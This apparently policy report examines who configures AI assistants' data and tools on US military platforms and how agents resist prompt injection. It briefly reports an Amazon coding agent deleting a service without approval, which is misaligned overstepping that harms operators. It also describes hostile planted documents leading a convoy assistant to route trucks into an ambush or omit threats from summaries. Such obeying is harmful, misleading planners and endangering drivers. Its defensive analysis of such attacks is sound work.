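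Unlike an office worker, who can avoid some suspicious documents, an intelligence platform may have to take in captured papers, intercepted messages and social media posts because the enemy wrote them. An opponent who expects a language model to process such material has a reason to write text intended to influence the model.

Suppose the convoy assistant retrieves a document with hostile text in it. There are three likely ways for the text to do harm:

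1. It leads the model to request that threat reports go to an outside address. If the assistant has no tool for sending messages, the attempt fails.
2. It leads the model to draft an order for the road where an ambush is waiting. The planner asked for an order and the road is on the permitted list, so the call passes.
3. It leads the model to leave the ambush out of its summary. There is no improper tool call for the platform to check.

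Shi and colleagues say their defence does not cover attacks that stay within the access a task needs, or attacks on the text a model writes. In the convoy example, these may well be the attacks most useful to an enemy, who would gain more from getting the trucks onto a chosen road than from stealing a report.

### Experiments on restricting agents

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do banking, workplace chat, travel and office tasks while some of the data they read contains hidden instructions. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

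Shortening the list of tools a model can use does little on its own to stop attacks. In the partly simulated tests of *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a single disguised attack succeeded 63 percent of the time without a defence and 53 percent of the time with a list of approved tools. When the attacker could try up to 25 times, the rates were 100 and 85 percent. This is probably because attackers can often use the same tools that the task requires. An instruction in the prompt to resist attacks cut the single-attempt rate to 29 percent, but the rate with up to 25 attempts was still 100 percent. That last result depends on the researchers' assumption that such guardrails weaken with repeated attempts.

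A fuller set of policy checks worked much better in the same tests. It reduced the average worst harm caused by a persistent attacker from 6.69 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 10. Even when the researchers treated the model itself as compromised, no severe action went through, although 23 percent of attacks still achieved something.

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, applies least privilege to the details of each call and adjusts it as the task proceeds. It works in four steps:

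1. A language model reads the user's request, before any outside data arrives, and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what details.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that they do not allow.
3. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow nothing extra, they take effect at once. If they allow even one extra call, they need approval.

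Suppose the planner asks for a route and the initial rules cover roads, threat reports and drafting. A report that a bridge is down leads to a proposal to add bridge records, and this addition needs approval. Once the assistant has identified the right transport company, the rules can narrow to that company automatically. If hostile text leads to a proposal for a new tool that sends reports elsewhere, the solver detects the expansion and someone can refuse it.

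With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The reported loss of useful work was small. The system was set to approve every proposed expansion of the rules, as a careless user might, so these results do not depend on anyone spotting a bad proposal. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, it fell to zero. Only 6 percent of rule changes needed approval, so a reviewer would have far less to read than if every tool call required confirmation.

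*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that people make errors when writing them by hand. An independent test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), ran Progent with a weaker, open-weight model and found much larger drawbacks. Attacks succeeded only about 2 to 4 percent of the time, even when designed to get around Progent. But while under attack, the agent completed 20.8 percent of workplace chat tasks instead of 47.5 percent, and 28.5 percent of office tasks instead of 56.3 percent. Each task also took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

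The office tasks show the drawback most clearly. None of the attacks on them had succeeded without Progent, so adding it halved the useful work without preventing any attacks. A stronger model might write better rules and lose less useful work, as the original results suggest.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, explains that one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, while a second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot call tools. The software that runs the plan records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call. Hostile text can change a value, such as the name of a road, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

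*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, but Shi and colleagues say that it reduces utility and requires changes to the agent's internal design. For the convoy, the main difficulty would be writing a suitable policy. A rule that rejected any road chosen with the help of an untrusted document would prevent the ambush, but it would also block most legitimate orders, since threat reports are supposed to influence the choice of road.

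*SPILLWAY* (2026) checks only the target of each action. If a target appears in retrieved data but not in the user's request, the call passes only if a read-only tool returned the target in a field meant for that kind of value, or if a fixed rule covers it. A transport company's ID from the unit records would pass, while an address from the remarks in a threat report would not. The standard AgentDojo attack never redirected an action under this defence, and an attacker trained by trial and error succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on average. SPILLWAY also preserved more useful work under attack than the other defences compared. It would still let through an order for the ambushed road, because the road's ID comes from a field meant for such IDs.

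### From office tasks to military platforms

A defence that works on one kind of agent can fail on another. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut useful work by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with measurements. Training the model to resist injection did help. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a 1 percent attack rate on one kind of agent will carry over to another.

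Palantir's action types probably suit these defences better than typed commands do. "Submit movement order" has a fixed name and fixed fields, so a rule can limit which company or road an order names. A function that runs a programmer's code is harder to restrict, because the same call may do many things. The results are therefore more likely to carry over to a convoy assistant with a few simple actions than to an agent that writes software for the platform.

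A foreign intelligence service can plant many documents. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a rule that blocks one document will often block the other 99. Attackers also cannot normally see how a model on a classified network responds, so they would find it harder to improve their attacks than researchers do.

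The biggest gap may be in what the benchmarks count as a successful attack. An office attack typically succeeds when it sends money or data to the wrong place. On a military platform, an attack could succeed just by producing a false summary, which a defence that checks only tool calls would not detect. The reported attack rates are therefore better evidence of whether the convoy assistant would leak its reports than of whether it would recommend a safe road.

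### Official advice on agents' permissions

The most direct official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its US co-authors include the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, which announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

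The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend checking permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct only when the agent started. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

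According to Palantir's manual, its platform re-evaluates access policies at each interaction, so it can meet some of this advice. Following the rest depends on the customer. For example, running an overnight agent with a major's full permissions would go against the advice, even though the software allows it.

The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, although they acknowledge at the start of the guidance that agents increasingly operate in defence and support mission-critical work. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the convoy assistant, whose threat reports are sensitive and whose mistakes could kill drivers. The agencies say that evaluation methods capture real conditions only partly, and that until methods and standards mature, organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A headquarters that used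 the assistant anyway could at least limit it to writing drafts, which the planner can discard, and have the intelligence staff check the road before she submits the order.

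## Who decides the configuration

Somebody has to decide that the convoy assistant may only write drafts, and somebody could later reverse that decision. Configuration authority is the power to decide which sources and tools a model gets. Several people usually share it, because an assistant's reach depends on five decisions:

| Decision | Example from the convoy assistant | Who would normally make it |
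|---|---|---|
| Connecting a data source | Linking the platform to the intelligence staff's store of threat reports | The data's owner agrees, and the integrator's engineers build the link |
| Labelling the data | Marking a report secret because it could identify an informant | An official with classification authority, or staff who follow that official's rules |
| Exposing the data to a model | Adding threat reports to the assistant's sources | The assistant's builder, within limits that administrators set |
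| Offering a tool | Adding "submit movement order" to the assistant's list | The builder, ideally with the agreement of the commander whose trucks will move |
| Approving the system | Letting the platform run on a secret network | An authorizing official, who accepts the security risk |

If different people make these decisions, any one of them can keep a threat report from reaching the assistant, whereas a single mistake is enough to let the report through if one person makes them all.

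If a sergeant's route assistant could use a general's permissions, restricting the application would offer no protection if the sergeant could lift the restrictions. Someone outside the sergeant's unit should have to approve any change that loosens them. Whether MSS has such a rule is not public.

The person entitled to make a decision may not be the one able to carry it out. For example, a colonel may be entitled to choose which tools an assistant can use, while only a Palantir engineer knows how to change the list. The colonel then depends on the engineer to explain what each tool does, and an engineer with administrator rights might be able to change the list without asking the colonel.

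### Who may refuse to share data

A command can sometimes get more data added to MSS within a day. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that MSS teams had added new sources of signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. He did not say who else had to agree, or whether the language-model tools could search the new sources. A day leaves little time to work out what a new source might reveal when combined with the old ones.

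Engineers can also connect data before its owner has formally agreed. This has happened at the CDAO, where the Inspector General's audit of Advana found 78 source systems that lacked the required agreements.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened the data owners' position further in a memo of 9 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, authorizes the CDAO to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". Anyone who denies a CDAO request for data must justify the denial to the undersecretary for research and engineering within seven days. The undersecretary then either fixes the problem or takes it to the deputy secretary, so data owners can still refuse a request, but their refusal is no longer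 final.

Suppose the agency that runs the informant near kilometre 31 refuses to release its reports for convoy planning. Under the memo, it has a week to justify the refusal to an official who knows much less about the informant. The security guidelines may still protect the reports, and a good explanation may persuade the official. But the agency now has to defend its refusal, while the CDAO only has to state a valid purpose for its request, not show that the request is worth the risk.

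The rule applies to users with clearances, and a language model has no clearance. If the reports were released to the planner, it would therefore be unclear whether her assistant may also read them. Officials might treat the assistant as an extension of the planner, which would be reasonable if it used her permissions but much less so if it had its own account.

Hegseth had some reason to be impatient. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the memo was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, and it directed the Department's components to meet a four-year-old goal of making their data centrally available. Parts of the Department had also been able to refuse AI tools. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* recounts how the Army blocked NIPRGPT, an earlier chatbot that about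 700,000 people used for unclassified work, over concerns about "cybersecurity and data governance". The account is too brief to show whether this was sensible caution or needless obstruction.

### Who writes the labels

Every marking filter depends on someone having labelled the data correctly. Hundreds of Pentagon officials can make original classification decisions, which determine for the first time whether information is secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an official notice from August describing high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

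On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an AI-aided classification system that the Air Force had developed. The trial is to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the Department's original classification decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use.

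Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human labelling errors but might also misclassify information faster. He also warned that an adversary could combine pieces of information that were declassified separately. The fuel, bridging and river reports that together revealed an attack posed the same problem.

If the labelling software wrongly marks the culvert report top secret, the planner's assistant can't retrieve it. If it wrongly marks an informant's report unclassified, the report can reach a network where thousands of people build their own agents. Whoever configures the labelling software would therefore influence every assistant that relies on its labels, even without changing those assistants' settings.

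### Authorization to operate

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system on a government network. Gabriele Chiulli was the authorizing official for the Army's NGC2 prototype, and the memo about users who could open everything shows how a critical official in that role can help.

Some configuration happens before a model is approved. A former defense official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that preparing a model for GenAI.mil means finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model will use and anticipating what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. For ChatGPT, the work began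 in February 2026 and the product went live at the end of August.

Other systems take longer. Stanley said in September that going from a first call for proposals to an ATO could take 18 months, and he called the approvals one of the "clear bottlenecks", according to Defense One. In GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, he put the ATO process alone at up to two years and described a trial in which AI agents do some of the compliance work, such as writing the long documents, which could save months of work. An authorizing official may then base a decision about an AI system on a model's description of it, so somebody should check the description against the system's actual settings.

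In his memo, Hegseth tells the Department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing and to ATOs. He calls for rapid reciprocity, under which one organisation accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. He also tells the undersecretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the annual defense act for 2026 also sets binding rules, which the board cannot waive. But much of the detailed procedure for approving systems is departmental policy, so the board's power could be considerable.

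### Maven Smart System

Palantir builds MSS, and for several years the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the CDAO split most of the responsibility for Maven. On 9 March 2026, Feinberg ordered NGA to transfer administration and oversight of MSS to a CDAO program office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Particle News' *Pentagon Makes Palantir's Maven an Official Program of Record*, a summary of Reuters reporting, gives a 30-day deadline for the change in oversight. Future contracts were to go through the Army.

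Feinberg also moved the authorizing official's role from NGA to the research and engineering directorate under Emil Michael. That directorate had already gained control of the CDAO in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On paper, one undersecretary now supervises the office that runs MSS, can authorize the system, rules when data owners refuse that office, and has a board that can waive requirements.

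This arrangement lets a single official settle a dispute in days, and Congress knows whom to question. But it removes some of the independence that made Chiulli's memo possible. Chiulli reported to the Army's chief information officer, while an MSS authorizing official with similar concerns would be criticising their own undersecretary's program.

Feinberg wrote that making MSS a permanent program would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). By August, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was the program's director (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). In November, an anonymous source said that she no longer held the job, and the Pentagon would not confirm who did (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization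 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). By then the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence", and its website named only its two most senior officials. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The post may well be filled, but outsiders can't tell who would answer for a bad configuration.

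Even less is known about the people below the director, who would make most of the daily decisions. Stanley testified that the Maven team had placed engineers alongside military users, and that the CDAO and European Command had jointly developed a command-and-control version of MSS. According to Harper, he said at a September conference that operators take the process and "reconstruct it". These remarks suggest that the commands have real influence over how people use MSS, but not whether an officer at a command can add a source or a tool to an assistant or has to ask Palantir or the program office.

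A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop in April that MSS could in theory become a platform for "doing targeting off of it, rather than just coming up with targets". Such a change might need only one more action type on an assistant's list, and perhaps no new ATO, so it matters who may edit that list. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worried instead that formal program status might stifle the innovation behind Maven, which she told DefenseScoop had succeeded because it had "very little structure".

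### Thunderforge

Thunderforge, a military planning pilot, divides the work among more companies. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as its first users. Scale AI leads the pilot. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the system combines Anduril's Lattice data-sharing software with language models from Microsoft and Scale. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes a slightly different split, in which Anduril builds Scale's language-model capability into Lattice's modelling and simulation software and Microsoft provides further language-model technology.

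Because the companies divide the work, no single company would control everything an assistant could access and do. If the convoy planner used such a system, Anduril's software would presumably determine which feeds were available, and Scale's engineers would choose what an agent could do with them. Defense One (2025) describes Lattice as combining data from drones and other sensors. A planning agent would also need records of bridges, ports and fuel stocks, but the companies' announcements do not name the systems that would supply them.

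Thunderforge's announced uses are automating staff procedures, helping to draft plans and running simulated wargames to compare courses of action. These mostly involve fetching data or producing proposals. Scale promised that its agents would work "always under human oversight" but did not explain who would approve what. The Defense Innovation Unit and Scale told Breaking Defense that the system would handle classified information at multiple levels, so at least one authorizing official must have been part of the plan, though the coverage does not name one.

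Thunderforge's current status is hard to establish. In May 2026, Scale received a $500 million Pentagon contract to help sift through data and assist decisions, five times the size of its September 2025 deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The contract shows growing demand for Scale's products, but not that Thunderforge became more than a prototype. Stanley's testimony the same month listed projects with both commands but not Thunderforge. That omission may not reflect the project's status, since another office had launched the pilot.

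### Agents that staff build on GenAI.mil

On 10 March 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. This feature of Google's Gemini lets staff create their own agents by describing them in ordinary language. All three million personnel were eligible to use it.

By mid-April, less than five weeks later, they had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in over 1.1 million sessions, according to a Pentagon official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*. That is an average of about 11 sessions per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. Since popular agents can have thousands of sessions a week, most agents probably had far fewer than 11 in total.

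Later figures are hard to reconcile with these. In May, Stanley told Congress that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents. In June, the CDAO (2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Stanley may have left out agents that people built but never used, or he may have relied on an older count.

Staff were under some pressure to take part. Hegseth had told the whole workforce to use AI every day (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that employees were "pressurized to use it" because the Department had lost staff and the war with Iran had added work (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). Overworked employees with deadlines are probably less careful when deciding what an agent may read.

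Officials have published little about the data these agents can reach. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the agents can "ingest various data sources" but doesn't list them. Its examples include turning images into memos and analysing financial data. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), mentions drafting award nominations and breaking large goals into checklists. In June, the CDAO moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents to GenAI.mil, but did not say whether staff-built agents can use it.

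The published examples all fetch data or produce drafts. None changes an official record or sends an instruction to an outside system, which fits one official's complaint that GenAI.mil would not connect to an email inbox. ChatGPT, one of the newer products on GenAI.mil, has a similar feature called custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with saved instructions. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use them for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but the public accounts do not describe a technical limit that enforces this intention.

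A builder's decisions start to affect other people once the agent is shared. The Department advertised that teams could share agents for "immediate deployment". Suppose the convoy planner attaches a spreadsheet of fuel stocks to an agent that drafts supply requests, then shares the agent with 200 colleagues. Those who lack access to the spreadsheet could still get the figures by asking the agent, unless the platform checks each colleague's access to the file. The announcements do not state whether it does. Until she knows, the planner should attach only files that all 200 may read.

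GenAI.mil had apparently not reached secret networks by September 2026. In May, a Department of War notice named eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that would help deploy AI at IL6 and IL7. Officials use "IL7" for systems above secret, although the usual scale ends at IL6. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, spoke of taking GenAI.mil itself to both levels, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In September, the Pentagon official James Mazol still described the move to secret and top secret networks as being in the future, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

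Other language-model tools already work with secret data. The Army's CamoGPT can process it, according to SOAA, and MSS has its own assistants. But there does not yet seem to be a secret network where any employee can build an agent in an afternoon. If officials bring Agent Designer to a secret network, the planner could attach threat reports instead of fuel figures, and a sharing mistake would be far more serious.

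### Agent Network

Agent Network, one of the seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's memo, is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The CDAO leads the project with several regional commands. Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defense contractors, reports that the project builds on technology from Palantir and from Lumbra, a company that coordinates AI agents. The CDAO's *Organization* page describes a phased plan that starts with a framework for agents and puts the first targeting agents into use within a year.

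When the Pentagon announced the tools in June, it said they would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It also said Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

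Two configuration decisions could still matter a great deal. The first is what the agent can access. An agent that scans around the clock has no signed-in user for much of the time, so it probably needs a service identity with standing access to many sources, and somebody has to set the limits of that account. The second is how the agent narrows down what it finds. If 50 objects qualify as possible targets and the commander chooses from the five shown, the agent's configuration has already removed the other 45. The public descriptions do not identify who makes either decision.

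### Approving a platform and reviewing its agents

Officials argue that central approval makes it safe for staff to build agents freely. Their reasoning is that nobody needs to inspect each agent if none can cross the platform's boundaries. The official who gave Breaking Defense the figures said the IL5 authorization proves that the platform "meets rigorous security controls" within clear operational boundaries. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the CDAO, praised a test team that evaluates the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI.

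They also argue that delay is the larger danger. Hegseth's memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Mapes said the military could not take five to ten years to bring in something new. Stanley called the old way of working "the most risky course of action". They are partly right. A convoy can hit a bomb because a threat report sat for months in a system nobody had permission to connect.

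The objection is that the reviewers who grant a platform its ATO cannot examine an agent that nobody has built yet. An agent can stay inside every boundary and still do harm. Suppose someone builds a route-planning agent on GenAI.mil and forgets to include bridge weight limits. The agent would leak nothing and break no rule, but it might recommend a bridge that cannot carry a fuel truck. Breaking Defense cites a Financial Times report of a civilian case in which an Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted a service and started over in order to upgrade it. The agent did not need a person's approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

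Published criticism comes close to making this objection. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* argues that standard tests are difficult to establish when the word "agent" covers everything from a simple script to an autonomous decision-support system. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says that effective oversight has to continue through an AI program's purchase, training, refinement and deployment, so a single approval at the start would not meet its standard.

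Reviewing every agent would be impractical, however. At an hour each, 103,000 agents would take one person about 50 working years, and staff were building roughly 3,000 more each day. Most of these agents are probably harmless. One that drafts award nominations from its owner's files can do little damage if it works badly, so the platform's approval seems sufficient.

A better rule would require a review when an agent's reach grows, such as when its builder shares it beyond a small team, connects it to a live data source or gives it a tool that changes records. If 1 percent of the agents met one of those conditions, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year for one person. That is a small delay compared with the two years that the ATO process alone can take. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to shorten the paperwork for platforms but a poor reason to skip the review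 of a widely shared agent. The reviewer should be someone other than the builder. If the agent proposes targets, the reviewer should also come from outside the office that Hegseth's memo requires to measure its projects by deployment speed.

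## What say developers have over data and tools

A developer does not normally choose an assistant's data or tools, but it can influence what the assistant does through contract terms, the model's training, filters that run alongside the model, the choice of where the model runs, and on-site staff with security clearances.

### The five levers

A contract could list the data sources and tools that the customer may connect to the model. The military contract terms that are public instead limit what the model may be used for. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, would not stop the convoy planner's headquarters from adding "submit movement order" to her assistant's tools without telling the developer.

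Training affects what the model outputs, but it cannot disconnect a data source or take a tool off the platform's list. A developer could train its model to refuse to pick human targets, and the refusal would remain whatever network the model ran on. It would depend on how the input was worded, however, so the model might call a strike tool that a builder had named "assign task" and described vaguely.

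A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks the text going into or out of the main model. Tool calls are text, so a filter can block one before the platform runs it. This is the closest a developer can come to setting a tool permission from outside the platform, but it works only if the filter is allowed to block calls and the developer controls its settings.

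Hosting gives a developer cruder control over data. If a developer kept its model off secret networks, the model could not read the threat reports stored there. Once the model is on such a network, the choice of host does not determine whether it receives only the reports' dates or the informants' names as well. Hosting also affects the developer's other controls, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the filters or withdraw the service, while one that hands over a copy may be unable to do either.

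A developer's cleared staff might see an assistant's configuration and even help write it. They are probably the developer's best chance of influencing which sources and tools a particular assistant gets. But the customer decides what they may see and whether to take their advice.

For tools, training, filters and configuration combine as an intersection:

calls that run = calls the model makes ∩ calls the filters pass ∩ calls the platform permits

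The developer may control the first two sets, but neither can add anything to the third. For example, the developer could stop the convoy assistant from submitting an order that headquarters wanted, but could not give the assistant access to another division's trucks.

### Claude's route to classified networks

Much of the public evidence about developers' control over data and tools comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the company had to explain its technical access in court.

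Palantir's arrangement for bringing Claude to classified networks, announced in November 2024, used Amazon's cloud business to host the model. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

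The order describes three protections in commercial Claude: training, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov had a much weaker filter, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans restrict how a model is used rather than which data and tools it can access, so the convoy assistant could have read every threat report and submitted every movement order without breaching either.

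A developer's safeguards can hinder government work even when the platform has the right data and tools. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The order does not establish whether the refusals came from training or a filter.

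### What Anthropic could see and change

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the company's access in a sworn declaration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it for several findings:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and has no other role in deploying it.
- It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.
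- It cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is in use on the Pentagon's systems.
- A deployed model does not change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install that.
- The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model, partly with prompts that imitate real uses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

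Judge Rita Lin treated these points as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them. The lack of dispute is weaker evidence than an engineer's inspection of the network would be, but the government had been running Claude for more than a year and had strong reason to produce contrary evidence if it had any.

The order does not cover who chose Claude's data sources or tools. Anthropic could not see the model's input, including any retrieved records or tool descriptions, so it could have learned what the convoy assistant was able to read or do only from Palantir, the Pentagon or a user. The order describes the prime contractor, which acts as the integrator, only as receiving the model and helping to test it.

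### The Pentagon's claims against Anthropic

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also thought that in surveillance the model might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". This second concern is about data access, since an agent with a broad query tool can fetch far more than anyone asked for.

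On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

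The government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He made several claims about Anthropic's power over Claude.

The most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael repeated this in a declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin concluded that the claim had been "entirely unfounded".

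The remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly build harmful behaviour into a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and controls when to install it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so the concern has some merit. But it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

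Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon there to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The two accounts are compatible, because an offer to grant exceptions makes a ban more flexible, but an officer who urgently needs one would still have to ask a company for permission. In either account, the dispute was about a use of Claude, and nobody alleged that Anthropic had asked to choose its data or tools.

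Finally, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The executive had raised it with a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The record does not show whether the question concerned Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The incident suggests that a developer might learn of a deployment by talking to the integrator.

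### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief.

Lin's court in California heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law. On 27 August 2026, she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as sabotage, not at open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

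The government appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause it until the other court ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the August judgment.

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At arguments in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

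On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems, whether by the Pentagon or its contractors, as a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers, among other things, attempts to "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. The majority gave these words neutral meanings, so that to deny is to decline to allow something, and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology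 trade group, supported Anthropic in the case and criticizes the ruling, but it sets out both readings.

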